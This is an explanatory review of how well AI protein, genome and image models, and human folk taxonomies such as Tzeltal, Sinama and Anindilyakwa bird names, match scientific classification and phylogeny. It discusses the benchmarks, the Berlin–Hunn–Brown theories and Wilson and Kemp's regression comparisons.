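$$\text{normRF} = \frac{\text{splits found in only one tree}}{\text{total splits in both trees}}.$$

Suppose two trees of five species each have two internal splits. If they share one split, two of the four splits are unmatched, so the score is 0.5. Identical trees score 0, and trees with no split in common score 1.

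The benchmark has 1,533 trees from published studies (TreeBase) and 9,586 trees of gene families (TreeFam). The simplest baseline is Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two sequences have different letters.

| Method | TreeBase | TreeFam |
|---|---|---|
| Standard alignment and tree building | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Phyla, trained to recover trees | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Hamming distance | 0.75 | 0.75 |
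| ESM2, a protein model (650M parameters) | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| ProGen2-Large, a protein model | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Evo 2 (7B parameters) | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Existing protein models seem to capture some ancestry, but much less than a conventional alignment does. On TreeFam, six of the seven protein models beat Hamming distance. On TreeBase, all of them lose to it, but TreeBase is hard even for the standard method. Ektefaie and colleagues' conclusion that the models "consistently fail to recover phylogenetic structure" therefore seems too strong.

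Evo 2 came last or close to last on both sets. These trees come from individual proteins, while Goodfire averaged over samples of whole genomes, so the result doesn't directly contradict Goodfire's. It does suggest that if Evo 2 contains a tree of life, the tree doesn't appear in every comparison.

The best learned model in the table, Phyla, has only 24 million parameters. Its developers trained it to make the distances between sequences reproduce the correct branching. When they trained the same architecture to fill in missing amino acids, the usual objective for protein models, its scores worsened to 0.83 and 0.79. So a good match with a phylogeny may depend on whether the training included the phylogeny.

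### Photographs with and without a taxonomy

Image models are often given the taxonomy during training. BioCLIP 2 learns by matching photographs to text that includes each organism's full lineage from kingdom to species. Training moves the model's representation of a finch photograph towards that of a label that shares most of its words with other finches' labels. Gu and colleagues credit these hierarchical labels for the clustering of related species in the model. When BioCLIP 2 matches Linnaean classification, it is therefore partly matching its own training labels.

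Even a scientific name may be enough to teach a model part of the taxonomy. *Hierarchical Conditioning of Diffusion Models Using Tree-of-Life for Studying Species Evolution* (2024) compares image generators that receive the species in different forms. With arbitrary class labels, the distances between species did not resemble the phylogeny. With scientific names they did, because the first word of a name is the genus. The names did not help with how genera relate to one another, and a code built from the evolutionary tree gave the closest match.

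BioCLIP 2 also learned patterns that weren't in its labels. It arranged Darwin's finches by beak size, and as the training data grew, it separated freshwater fish from saltwater fish more clearly. These findings are useful, but they aren't evidence that the model inferred ancestry independently of its labels, and grouping fish by habitat may even conflict with grouping them by descent.

A fairer test uses a model that was never given a hierarchy. In *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning*, Sun (2026) trained an image model to distinguish more than 10,000 bird species, treating each species as an equally separate category. Sun then measured how closely the model's vectors for 198 species followed an evolutionary tree.

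The measure, called Blomberg's K, compares how much related species resemble each other with what a simple model of evolution predicts. In that model, Brownian motion, each trait drifts at random, and two species share all of the drift that happened before they split. If the tree is $T$ million years deep and two species shared a lineage for the first $s$ million, their expected correlation is $s/T$. Two birds that split 10 million years ago on a tree 90 million years deep have an expected correlation of $80/90 \approx 0.89$. A K of 1 means relatives resemble each other as much as this model predicts.

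The bird model's K was 0.415. That is above chance, since the highest value in 999 random shuffles of the species was 0.363, but far below 1. Along one axis K reached 2.08, which Sun takes as evidence that the main direction of visual variation follows ancestry. But the method picks the axis with the strongest evolutionary signal, and shuffled data reached 1.33 on that axis, so 1 is too low a threshold there.

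The model learned only from appearance, so its errors are easy to understand. It put tinamous, which are relatives of ostriches, deep among chickens and pheasants because they are plump birds that live on the ground. It also grouped swallows with swifts, and falcons with hawks and owls. Traditional classification put falcons with hawks too, because naturalists had only appearance to go on. Whether that grouping is a mistake depends on which scientific system is the standard, and folk names may also match the older system better.

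### Can current models name the groups?

Bio-VQA tests a different kind of knowledge. Rayeed and colleagues showed 18 open-weight models 100,000 photographs of organisms from ten groups and asked them to name each organism at each taxonomic rank. The table compares the models' average share of exact answers with the shares for BioCLIP 2 and for a rule that always gives the most common answer.

| Rank | Average of 18 models | Most common answer | BioCLIP 2 |
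|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 0.725 | 0.500 | 0.925 |
| Class | 0.545 | 0.100 | 0.874 |
| Order | 0.541 | 0.111 | 0.821 |
| Family | 0.382 | 0.060 | 0.775 |
| Genus | 0.247 | 0.035 | 0.691 |
| Scientific name | 0.123 | 0.001 | 0.544 |

The phylum score is less impressive than it looks because half of the photographs show chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates. Increasing model size mainly improved scores at the broad ranks. In one family of models, going from 8 to 38 billion parameters raised the score by 18.7 points for class but only 6.5 for scientific name. BioCLIP 2 had an advantage because the photographs come from its training collection and it chose from a fixed list of names.

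These numbers probably understate what the models can distinguish. The models were right 3.9% of the time when asked for an organism's common name, but 64.5% of the time when given four options for the same photographs, where guessing would give 25%. So failing to produce a name is poor evidence that a model lacks the category. The benchmark also excludes commercial models and step-by-step reasoning, so the table doesn't describe the strongest systems of late 2026. The table has no human score either, and most people would presumably do badly at naming the family of a beetle or a moss.

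Rayeed and colleagues give partial credit using Wu–Palmer similarity, which researchers use with WordNet, but they apply it to the biological hierarchy. A model therefore loses less credit for mistaking a warbler for a thrush than for mistaking it for a fungus. This is sensible, but it means the choice of taxonomy affects how much credit a wrong answer gets as well as which answers are right.

### When ecologists check dictionary labels

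ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, and 269 of the 1,000 classes in its most widely used version are wild animals. In *Bugs in the Data* (2022), Alexandra Luccioni and David Rolnick judged those classes by a different standard, asking expert ecologists to check all 13,450 validation images in them. Of those images, 12% had the wrong label, and in some classes more than 90% did. Many classes were also ill-defined or overlapped.

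A photograph of the wrong species is an error by any standard, and better annotation would fix it, but overlapping classes come from the vocabulary. ImageNet has separate classes for the African elephant, the Indian elephant and the "tusker", which WordNet defines as any mammal with prominent tusks. It also has separate classes for the common newt and the "eft", a young newt living on land. Neither "tusker" nor "eft" is a species, so neither belongs in a biological classification, but both are English words that a dictionary should include.

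Because of the overlap, a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer. If it labels a photograph "African elephant" and the answer key has "tusker", it loses a point even though both descriptions are true. Changing the classes to fit biology would fix that, but it would also remove distinctions that English speakers make, such as the one between a young animal and an adult.

### Knowledge that many people lack

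A person who has never heard that crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards still has a human concept of a crocodile. Asked to choose the odd one out from a lizard, a crocodile and a pigeon, that person will probably choose the pigeon. A model that chooses the lizard matches the evolutionary relationships but not the person's likely answer.

If a model's distances still match a phylogeny well after we control for crude sequence statistics and for taxonomic labels in the training data, the match is therefore evidence that the distances carry information about ancestry. This is useful to know about a model meant for biology, but it doesn't by itself make the model human-aligned.

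## How do people classify living things without formal biology?

People who have never studied biology still group animals and plants, and anthropologists have recorded many of these folk taxonomies in detail. One of the best documented comes from Tenejapa, a community in the highlands of southern Mexico that speaks Tzeltal, a Mayan language. The anthropologist Brent Berlin studied how people there classify plants, working with the botanists Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven. Hunn's *The Tenejapa Tzeltal Version of the Animal Kingdom* (1975) covers the animals.

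### Ranks in a folk taxonomy

In 1973 Berlin, Breedlove and Raven proposed that folk taxonomies everywhere have the same few ranks. Berlin developed the scheme in a 1992 book, and Atran treats the scheme's terms as standard in *Folk biology and the anthropology of science* (1998). The last column below gives Hunn's counts for Tzeltal animals.

| Rank | English examples | Tzeltal animal categories |
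|---|---|---|
| Kingdom, or "unique beginner" | animal, plant | 1 |
| Life-form | bird, tree | 6 |
| Intermediate | evergreen | 41, of which 40 have no name |
| Generic | robin, oak | 342 |
| Specific | white oak | 173 |
| Varietal | swamp white oak | 0 |

The theory centers on the folk generic. Generics outnumber the categories at any other rank, children learn them first, and their names are usually single words. Atran adds that people expect any plant or animal they meet to belong to some generic, even if they can't say which.

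There should be five to ten life-forms above the generics, which include most of the lower categories. A minority of generics divide into specifics, usually two or three kinds with two-part names. For example, the Tzeltal word for a robin is *toht*, and one kind is *k'an toht*, "yellow robin". In Tzeltal, 84% of animal generics have no subdivisions.

Categories of the same rank can be different numbers of steps from the top of a taxonomy. The Tzeltal mammal category leaves out armadillos, which Tzeltal speakers say have no hair and a back like a turtle's. It also leaves out bats because they fly, though people don't count them as birds either. "Bat" and "armadillo" come directly under "animal", while "dog" comes under "mammal", but all three are generics. This taxonomy puts a bat no closer to a mouse than to a swallow, unlike both the scientific table and the invented folk table for the five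 animals.

Hunn concluded that the Tzeltal system fits the 1973 principles, but in places the fit depends on what one counts. For example, the life-forms "bird" (110 generics) and "mammal" (46) contain 46% of all generics. The share reaches a majority (60%) only if much narrower groups, such as snakes and wasps, also count as life-forms.

No one in Tenejapa knows the whole classification system. Most of Hunn's information came from six people, who often disagreed about names. Hunn combined their answers into the knowledge of an imaginary "omniscient informant", who distinguishes five kinds of robin, more than any of the real informants did. Hunn argues that anyone in Tenejapa could learn to tell all five apart with enough experience. That may be true, but a model scored against this taxonomy is being compared with the combined knowledge of several people.

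The 1973 theory also held that the form of a name reveals its rank, but this rule has exceptions, which complicates building a benchmark from word lists. Boster points out in *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology* that English "dog" includes "hound" and "terrier", which have one-word names and subdivisions of their own, so the rule would make "dog" a life-form like "bird". In *The question of universals in ethnobiological nomenclature*, Si examined 22 languages of mainland Southeast Asia and found that the vast majority of generic names have two parts, especially for plants and fish.

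### Groups without names

Much of the structure in folk classification has no name. *Covert Categories and Folk Taxonomies* (Berlin, Breedlove and Raven, 1968) reports that one Tzeltal speaker's "tree" category had 166 categories directly below it, 138 of which had no further divisions. To test whether people saw groups between these two levels, the researchers wrote plant names on slips of paper and asked speakers to put together the ones most like each other. Speakers did this easily and consistently, and the researchers called the resulting unnamed groups covert categories.

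One such group of vines contained two gourds, a squash, a pumpkin and a perennial squash. The researchers showed a speaker all ten possible sets of three and asked which plant in each set was most different, much like the odd-one-out task that researchers now give to models. The speaker paired the two gourds three times, the squash and the pumpkin three times, and the perennial squash twice with the squash and twice with the pumpkin, but never paired a gourd with a squash or pumpkin.

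These answers imply a small tree, with the gourds on one branch and the other three plants on the other. Among those three, the squash and the pumpkin are closest. The speaker produced the same tree when asked to keep dividing the plants and explain each division, first separating hairy vines from spiny ones. Botanists also put the gourds in one genus and the other three plants in another. The detailed results come from one literate speaker, but others sorted the plants in similar ways.

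Hunn found 40 covert (unnamed) groups among the animals. For instance, Tzeltal speakers have no word for vultures in general, but they list the three local kinds together, sort them together and call them "companions".

Tzeltal has no settled word even for "animal". The nearest, *chanbalam*, often means only mammals, and just eight of 23 people applied it to all animals except humans. Hunn still thinks Tzeltal speakers have the wider concept, partly because their language has an ending used only for counting animals.

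*The Evolution of Inclusive Folk-Biological Labels and the Cultural Maintenance of Meaning* (Hong, 2023) found the same instability in 23 language communities in southwest China. People in each community agreed on the generic names of the pictured animals but disagreed about which ones the broadest word covered. In one Yi community, 42% of people applied it to all the animals, 33% to mammals and birds, and 25% to mammals only.

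Hong suggests that schools and religions keep such broad words stable. Missionaries among the Lisu coined a word for all animals that literally means "all kinds of meat". In a strongly Christian county, 18 of 22 people recognised it, compared with 2 of 18 in a less religious town about 130 km away. The samples are small and not random, and years of schooling didn't predict how broadly an individual used the local word. Still, a benchmark that treats "animal" as the natural top category for everyone may be testing a concept people learn at school or church.

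### Which broad groups get names first?

In the late 1970s the anthropologist Cecil Brown proposed that languages gain life-form words in a fixed order, much as Berlin and Paul Kay had proposed for colour words. For plants, "tree" comes first, followed by a word for small non-woody plants, which Brown called "grerbs". "Bush" or "vine" comes next, and then the remaining terms, including "grass". For animals, "bird", "fish" and "snake" come first, in any order. "Mammal" and "wug" (worms and bugs) come next, either as separate categories or as a single one.

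Brown's explanation was mainly perceptual. Birds, for example, are easy to recognise as a group because they have wings, feathers and beaks, while trees stand out because they are large and woody. Brown also thought that because city dwellers know fewer species, they need general words more.

Randall and Hunn (1984), in *Do Life-Forms Evolve or Do Uses for Life?*, object that the evidence came largely from dictionaries and other rough translations. Brown had listed Sinama, a language of the southern Philippines, as having words for "tree" and "herb", based on English equivalents in an article Randall had written on another subject. When Randall later interviewed 17 speakers in detail, he found that *kayu*, the supposed word for "tree", meant something closer to "plant with useful wood". Nearly half the speakers named a crooked, many-stemmed mangrove among their first five examples, because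 it makes good firewood. Only two mentioned the coconut palm, although all 17 lived on coconut plantations. *Sagbot*, the supposed word for "herb", meant useless plants and, in some villages, also waste paper.

By this account, the only clear plant life-form in Sinama is "vine", which should come late in Brown's order. Brown's survey found only four languages with a single plant life-form, and in one of them it was also "vine". With Sinama added, two of the five languages don't fit the order.

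Brown (1982) offers a possible reply by separating general-purpose categories, which follow visible gaps in nature, from special-purpose ones, which depend on things like habitat, edibility or sacredness. If *kayu* is special-purpose, it isn't a counterexample. But then a researcher has to know why speakers group plants together before deciding whether a language fits the sequence, and dictionaries rarely include that information. It seems safer to treat Brown's sequence as a rough tendency in vocabulary than as a law about concepts.

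Schooling makes the evidence harder to interpret. Sinama speakers who had been to school often translated their word *manuk-manuk* as "bird" and discussed whether a bat was one. Several older people without schooling listed moths as examples of *manuk-manuk*, which astonished Randall's educated assistant. Some of the apparent agreement between languages could therefore come from European categories taught in school.

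### Nature, use and meaning

Berlin and Atran argue that the general-purpose taxonomy follows gaps that people perceive in nature. Their best evidence is that people recognise many categories they have no use for. Tzeltal speakers name 158 categories of birds, most with no known cultural importance. They live mainly by farming, yet they recognise 563 animal categories, not far short of their 720 plant categories.

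Atran also argues that these categories support predictions. Someone who learns that one cow can catch a disease will expect other cows, but not all animals, to be susceptible. In Atran's experiment, Lowland Maya and Midwestern Americans both preferred the generic rank for biological inferences, although the Americans knew relatively little about the species involved. Atran accepts that people also sort animals by use, but considers those classifications separate.

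Hunn came to think that this account neglects usefulness. Tzeltal speakers distinguish 42 kinds of ants, bees and wasps but only eight kinds of butterflies and moths. Hong, drawing on Hunn's later work, reports that they have detailed names for the caterpillars, some of which are edible and some of which damage crops. Visible differences alone don't easily explain why people would name the caterpillars more finely than the adults.

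But Hunn's own counts also include evidence against usefulness as the explanation. Tzeltal speakers divide "spider" into ten kinds but don't divide the turkey or the Muscovy duck, although both are domestic animals. Hays (1982), in *Utilitarian/Adaptationist Explanations of Folk Biological Classification*, thought that practical explanations could help, but listed problems of theory, method and evidence that their supporters had to solve first. One danger is that almost any category can look useful to someone searching for a use.

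The practical account works better for broad categories. Some Sinama speakers said that anchovies and flounders were "not exactly" fish, because they weren't good to eat. Other broad categories are residual, meaning that they hold whatever is left over. *Sagbot*, for example, covers plants that nobody needs. Even Brown defined "mammal" and "wug" partly as the large and small creatures that remain after people have named birds, fish and snakes.

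A third account gives more weight to social and ritual meaning. In 1967 Ralph Bulmer argued that the Karam of highland New Guinea do not count the cassowary as a bird partly because of how they relate to it. They call cassowaries their siblings and cousins and have a special ritual relationship with them. Bulmer thought the animal's huge size, hair-like feathers and inability to fly were not enough to explain the classification.

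Those who favour a perceptual explanation can answer that odd appearance is enough to exclude an animal, as the Tzeltal armadillo shows. Both explanations could be true, and one unusual bird is not enough evidence to distinguish between them. The Karam do recognise the cassowary as a distinct kind, and the dispute is over which larger group it belongs to.

Meaning can also matter below the generic rank. In one of Atran's own examples, the Itza' Maya of Guatemala distinguish "red" mahogany from "white", though the red is no redder than the white. They prefer the "red" wood for its deeper grain. Atran traces the names to a tradition that links red with the east wind, which brings rain, and white with the north wind, which brings deception.

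Ellen (1986), in *Ethnobiology, Cognition and the Structure of Prehension*, goes further and questions whether people have a separate general-purpose taxonomy at all. Ellen found that the Nuaulu of eastern Indonesia could put the same animal in different groups depending on the situation, and did not regularly separate classification by appearance from classification by other criteria. An anthropologist who discards the other criteria will be left with something that looks like biology. But Ellen also reports that a taxonomy works well for Nuaulu birds and reptiles, and less well for mammals, invertebrates and fungi. This difference is hard to explain if anthropologists simply impose the structure.

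In 1995 the psychologist Barbara Malt suggested a compromise, quoted in the ISKO Encyclopedia of Knowledge Organization's *Folk classification*. She proposed that nature mostly determines the categories at the middle levels, where living things fall into obvious groups, and that the human classifier matters more at higher levels and, to some extent, at lower ones. This fits most of the evidence. Hong's participants agreed on generics and disagreed about "animal", and the disputes over *kayu* and the cassowary also concern groups above the generic level.

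### How the method shapes the tree

Berlin, Breedlove and Raven drew opposite conclusions in 1966 and 1973 from essentially the same Tzeltal plant data. As Boster recounts, their 1966 paper counted every category that had no subdivisions. Sweet corn, popcorn and dent corn would count as three categories, although they all belong to one botanical species. Only 34% of the 200 categories in their sample matched a single species, and they concluded that there was no predictable correspondence. In 1973 they treated "corn" as the generic and its varieties as a lower rank, which made the folk and scientific systems look much more alike. Neither count is a mistake, since the first compares the most specific folk categories with scientific ones and the second compares the generics.

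The anthropologist Robert Randall raised a different problem in 1976. If someone agrees that a white pine is a kind of pine, a pine is a kind of evergreen and an evergreen is a kind of tree, the interviewer can draw a four-level taxonomy, even though the speaker may never have put those answers together before. Boster repeats Randall's comparison to food chains. People will agree that chickens eat worms, humans eat chickens and worms eat humans, but this doesn't show that they have a theory of food chains.

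Folk categories may not nest consistently. In Boster's example, people class the scrub oak as an oak and oaks as trees, but they call the scrub oak a shrub. A hierarchy built from the first two judgments would place the scrub oak under trees, which contradicts the third.

Ellen makes the related complaint that repeated two-way divisions in sorting tasks will always produce a hierarchy. Nuaulu speakers rarely ask whether one thing is "a kind of" another in ordinary life, so Ellen came to rely more on listening to them talk about animals.

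Boster worries that interviews about names give trees that are too shallow. A community with 512 generics would need 511 higher groups for a complete tree of two-way splits, but it typically names at most ten life-forms. Boster recommends a successive pile sort, in which people keep dividing their piles until every item is separate, because it recovers much finer judgments of similarity. Yet 512 items always take 511 splits, even if someone divides them at random, so the depth of the tree comes from the task. The splits are useful evidence when different people or different methods produce the same ones, as they did for the Tzeltal gourds and squashes.

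### From a folk taxonomy to a table of distances

Folk taxonomies are shallow, so a researcher who scores a model against a distance table built only from folk names will find many ties. The 110 Tzeltal bird generics, for example, form 5,995 pairs, all at the same distance because no named group comes between "bird" and the generics. Adding the unnamed vulture group would change the distance for only three pairs. To rank the rest, the researcher also needs sorting or triad data.

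Missing names also create false distances. In Hunn's taxonomy, 137 generics, 40% of the total, belong to no named life-form. If the only category two of them share is "animal", the tree puts them as far apart as a bat and a robin, though speakers may think them quite similar. Residual categories create the opposite error, because the tree puts two useless plants close together even if they have nothing else in common.

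Some categories also cut across one another. In Sinama, a vine can be *sagbot* if it is useless, *kayu* if its wood is useful, or a food plant if people eat it. A single hierarchy has room for only one of these placements, and the same limit applies to a benchmark that expects a model's features to form one hierarchy. Separate tables for appearance, use and habitat would keep the information, as long as researchers report which table a model matches.

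## How closely do folk and scientific classifications agree, and why?

Researchers can use pile sorts to build a complete folk tree and compare it with a scientific tree of the same species. Atran, Medin and Ross (2002) report such comparisons in *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge* for the Menominee (a Native American people in Wisconsin), other groups in the United States, and Lowland Maya. Between them, the participants sorted local mammals, reptiles, birds, trees, palms and freshwater fish. The researchers turned the piles into trees by average-link clustering, which starts with each species in its own group and repeatedly joins the two groups whose members are closest on average.

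The folk trees correlated with traditional scientific classifications at 0.75 on average at the level of the folk generic, but only at about 0.5 when broader groups were included. At 0.5, the scientific tree accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the folk distances, so these people wouldn't do especially well if scientific classification were the test of human-like concepts.

Some departures from scientific taxonomy come from appearance. The Itza' Maya, unlike Tzeltal speakers, put bats in the same life-form as birds. They also treat swallows and swifts as one generic, and Sun's image model made the same grouping from photographs. Others reflect local dangers. The Itza' group coral snakes with vipers, and they treat two trees with toxic sap as kinds of one generic, though botanists put them in different genera. But usefulness doesn't explain the whole system. The Itza' group the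 wild tapir with horses, as zoologists do, and they classify many plants they never use.

### Counting exact matches

A simpler measure is the share of folk categories that correspond to exactly one species. *Linguistic Ethnobiology* (Hunn and Brown 2011) reports 85% for 110 bird categories of the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, 61% for Tzeltal plant generics and 44% for Tzeltal animal generics. The last figure is low mainly because many invertebrate categories match a genus, family or order instead of a species. An index that Hunn designed to allow for this puts agreement for the Tzeltal animal generics at 92%.

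When folk and scientific classifications disagree, the folk classification isn't always wrong. Native American elders on the Columbia Plateau distinguish *mamīn*, whose roots are a favourite food, from *sasamit'a*, whose roots they say interest only groundhogs. The standard regional flora treated both as one species until laboratory work showed that the elders were right. The Koyukon of Alaska don't distinguish the common redpoll from the hoary redpoll. Hunn and Brown count this as lumping two species together, but the American Ornithological Society merged the two on its list in 2024, so the Koyukon category now matches a single listed species.

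Living in one place also makes it easier for folk classifications to agree with scientific ones. Atran and colleagues point out that among conspicuous organisms such as vertebrates and flowering plants, a genus often has only one local species. Where only one species of bear lives, for example, people can't misplace the boundaries between bear species.

### Hunn's measure of mismatch

In *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification*, Wilson and Kemp (2024) applied a graded measure that Hunn developed in the 1970s to bird names in three unrelated languages: Anindilyakwa from northern Australia, Tlingit from Alaska and Zapotec from southern Mexico. They compared the folk generics with two editions of the Clements Checklist. The 1974 edition relies mainly on visible form and behaviour, while the 2023 edition also reflects DNA studies.

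One example is the Anindilyakwa category *yukwurrijija*, which contains two kites, the little eagle, and one local falcon, but not a second local falcon, which has a different name. To score the category against the 1974 checklist, a researcher first finds the largest branches of the scientific tree that contain only *yukwurrijija*. One of the two branches holds the kites and the eagle. The other holds only the first falcon, because its genus also includes the second.

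The researcher then finds the smallest scientific group that contains both branches, which in 1974 is an order. It is one step above the first branch and three steps above the falcon (genus, family, order). The score is the larger number, 3. In general, if the branches are $m_1, m_2, \ldots$ and $A$ is the smallest group containing them all,

$$\text{dissimilarity} = \max_i \, \text{steps}(m_i, A).$$

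In the 2023 checklist, no order contains all four birds, so $A$ is the whole class of birds and the score rises to 4. A category that corresponds to a single branch scores 0. Because the score uses only the largest number, one falcon determines it, even though the other three birds form a valid scientific group.

| | Anindilyakwa | Tlingit | Zapotec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk generics | 77 | 86 | 68 |
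| Perfect matches, 1974 | 55 | 76 | 51 |
| Perfect matches, 2023 | 55 | 74 | 52 |
| Average dissimilarity, 1974 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Average dissimilarity, 2023 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

At least 70% of the categories in each language match the checklists perfectly. This agreement is high, but some of it is automatic, because a category with only one species always corresponds to a single branch. Tlingit has 86 categories for 130 species, so at least 42 of them must contain just one species, assuming no species belongs to two categories.

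The measure gives almost no reason to prefer the older checklist. Of the 231 categories, 216 fit both editions equally well, nine fit the 1974 edition better and six fit the 2023 edition better. Wilson and Kemp found that the confidence intervals for the two editions overlapped heavily in every language.

### Predicting which birds share a name

Hunn's measure can't compare folk categories with a phylogeny on equal terms, and it can't use physical similarity at all. Wilson and Kemp therefore turned to pairs of birds and asked whether the two birds in each pair share a folk generic name. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a shared name from the distance $d$ between the birds:

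$$P(\text{same name}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 d)}}.$$

The comparison used four measures of the distance between two birds. Two count the steps up the 1974 or 2023 checklist to the first group that contains both birds. The third, phylogenetic distance, is how far back the two lineages split, averaged over 250 plausible evolutionary trees. The fourth approximates how different the birds look by combining eleven traits, including body mass, beak shape, and leg, wing and tail length, from AVONET, a database of measurements for all living bird species.

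To compare the regressions, they used the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC} = k\ln N - 2\ln L,$$

where $k$ is the number of fitted parameters, $N$ the number of observations and $L$ the likelihood of the data under the fitted regression. Lower is better, and researchers usually take a gap of more than 10 as strong evidence.

| Distances used | Anindilyakwa | Tlingit | Zapotec |
|---|---|---|---|
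| None | 4,427 | 986 | 2,853 |
| 1974 checklist | 2,678 | 485 | 1,593 |
| 2023 checklist | 2,774 | 528 | 1,604 |
| Body measurements | 2,984 | 609 | 1,938 |
| Phylogeny | 3,085 | 686 | 2,060 |
| 1974 checklist and body measurements | 2,396 | 439 | 1,478 |

The 1974 checklist is the best single predictor in all three languages, and the phylogeny is the worst, behind even the eleven body measurements. Adding the body measurements to the 1974 distance improves the prediction in every language. For example, the little eagle and the whistling kite have similar bodies but are fairly far apart in the 1974 checklist. The checklist alone gives them a 0.39 probability of sharing a name, and adding the body measurements raises it to 0.66.

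Adding phylogenetic distance as a third predictor slightly improves the BIC for Tlingit and Zapotec, but its coefficient is positive, which would mean that more distant relatives are more likely to share a name after controlling for the other two distances. The positive sign is probably an artifact of the strong correlation between phylogenetic and 1974 distances (0.77 to 0.86).

The regression clearly favours the 1974 checklist, whereas Hunn's measure showed no robust difference. One likely reason is that the pairs in the regression aren't independent. The 190 Anindilyakwa species form 17,955 pairs, and each bird appears in 189 of them, so moving one falcon to another order changes many pairs at once. Large categories also count for more, because a category of 14 species contributes 91 pairs with a shared name, while a category of one species contributes none. The BIC counts every pair as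 separate evidence, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Even with this overstatement, the BIC gap between the checklists is only 10.7 for Zapotec.

The comparison with the phylogeny has a different weakness, because the regression assumes that each extra unit of distance changes the log-odds by the same amount. Phylogenetic distance is continuous, whereas the checklist distances take only a few values, so a differently shaped curve might suit the phylogeny better. The comparison between the two checklists avoids this problem because both count steps through the same ranks.

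A later version of *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* adds four languages: Innu, Saami, Tobelo and Tzeltal. With all seven languages, it again finds that Linnaean classification fits folk categories better than phylogeny does, and that Linnaean distance and physical similarity each help predict folk names. The evidence that Linnaean classification fits better than phylogeny is therefore broader than the evidence that the 1974 checklist fits better than its 2023 successor. Researchers could run the same regression on a model's groupings.

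### What the body measurements leave out

Nobody in these studies asked Anindilyakwa, Tlingit or Zapotec speakers how similar the birds look. AVONET has no data on colour, so two birds with the same build and completely different plumage would be at almost the same point. AVONET does record diet and foraging habits, but Wilson and Kemp left those out. The measurements also don't cover sound. As *Folk taxonomy and indigenous names for frogs in Zululand, South Africa* notes, the Nuaulu use calls to classify amphibians, and local bird names in Pakistan's Punjab province also rely on calls.

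Wilson and Kemp's defence is that birds' traits are correlated, so someone who attends to beaks and someone who attends to plumage may reach nearly the same judgment about which birds are alike. This is plausible for distinguishing a duck from a hawk, but less so for small songbirds with similar bodies and different colours.

Their own results suggest that the measurements leave out relevant traits. Adding phylogenetic distance to body distance improves the BIC by 391 for Anindilyakwa, 60 for Tlingit and 168 for Zapotec. Related birds tend to share colours, calls and habits, so ancestry may be a proxy for the missing traits. The 1974 checklist probably reflects some of these traits too, since ornithologists based it on what they could observe. A fuller measure of perceived similarity could therefore be a stronger predictor than the eleven measurements.

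### Common birds and large birds

Body mass might predict names for reasons other than appearance, because large birds are also more worth hunting. Abbott and Kemp (2020), in *Birds and Words*, tested how a bird's size and frequency affect its Zapotec name. They measured frequency using 660,223 sightings from the state of Oaxaca, reported by birdwatchers to the eBird database. If people name birds for practical reasons, common birds should be more likely to have their own names, because people would use those names more often.

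Common birds were more likely to have a name, while body mass made no difference. The eBird data cover the whole state, but Hunn collected the names in one village, San Juan Gbëë. Some of the unnamed birds may rarely or never appear there, which would produce part of this effect regardless of which local birds speakers chose to name.

Among the named birds, mass explained about 10% of the variation in how many species share a generic name, while frequency explained only 0.5%. Larger birds tend to share a name with fewer species. The largest category contains 14 hummingbirds, and Abbott and Kemp suggest that it is so large partly because Oaxaca has many hummingbirds that look alike. Hunn and Brown likewise report that folk systems divide small organisms less finely than large ones.

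Frequency didn't predict whether a bird has a short name, but it may affect which bird people treat as typical. The turkey vulture is called *pěch*, "vulture", while the black vulture has a longer name, *pěch-rúx*. Abbott and Kemp found six categories in which one species has the plain name, and in five of them that species was the one birdwatchers reported most often. The exception was the great horned owl, which many people in the village consider a bad omen. Six categories are too few to establish a rule, but the owl illustrates how a bird can be important without being common.

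Abbott and Kemp suspect that perceived similarity matters more than frequency, but they had no measure of similarity to test this. Wilson and Kemp later measured similarity but left out frequency, so neither study compares the two directly.

### The world's structure or shared perception?

The agreement between folk and scientific classification has two broad explanations. On the world-centred account, both systems reflect real divisions among living things. On the human-centred account, they agree because people everywhere, Linnaeus included, perceive animals and plants in much the same way.

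For most birds the two accounts predict the same categories, since close relatives usually look alike. Berlin described a classroom demonstration in which student volunteers sorted the skins of several brightly coloured Amazonian birds. Their piles matched the groupings used by ornithologists and by the local Huambisa and Aguaruna people. The students evidently didn't need to know the local culture. They could have succeeded because the species really are distinct, because people share a way of seeing them, or both.

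The accounts make different predictions when appearance is misleading, as with quails and buttonquails, which look similar but are not closely related. If people were tracking ancestry itself, better evidence about ancestry should have brought scientific classification closer to folk names. Wilson and Kemp's regressions suggest the opposite, and they conclude that the human-centred account explains the results better.

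Their evidence counts against the idea that people detect ancestry directly. It is weaker against a modest world-centred account, on which people perceive real differences that evolution has produced. Even the phylogeny, the worst of the four predictors, lowers the BIC for Anindilyakwa from 4,427 to 3,085. The elders who separated *mamīn* from *sasamit'a* must also have perceived some difference between the plants, and it marked a real boundary that botanists had missed.

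History also explains part of the agreement. Atran and colleagues describe how European naturalists built their system on familiar local categories. After Joseph Tournefort introduced the genus as a formal rank in 1694, naturalists used known European species as types and attached foreign species to them. Later they developed families from groups that ordinary people recognised but seldom named, such as cats and legumes. Linnaean classification therefore partly descends from European folk biology. This history can't by itself explain why it also fits the categories of Tlingit and Anindilyakwa speakers, who developed theirs independently.

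*Toward a Perceptual Model of Folk Biological Classification* (Hunn 1976) explains folk categories by both the differences among organisms and the way people perceive them. People perceive organisms as closer or farther apart according to their overall similarity in form and behaviour, and a category is a cluster with a clear gap around it. Evolution helps to produce these gaps, because species that live in the same place tend to have different ways of life and therefore to differ in body or behaviour. The gap is largest, relative to the variation inside the cluster, at the generic level. Boster adds that natural selection also shaped human minds, which makes it less surprising that people notice these gaps.

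Hunn's model also explains why the correlation between folk and scientific classifications falls when researchers include broader groups. People recognise a squirrel by its overall appearance, but they tend to define life-forms by a few features, such as a woody stem or the ability to fly. A category of "flying animals" would probably include flying squirrels but no other squirrels, splitting a group that both zoologists and ordinary people recognise.

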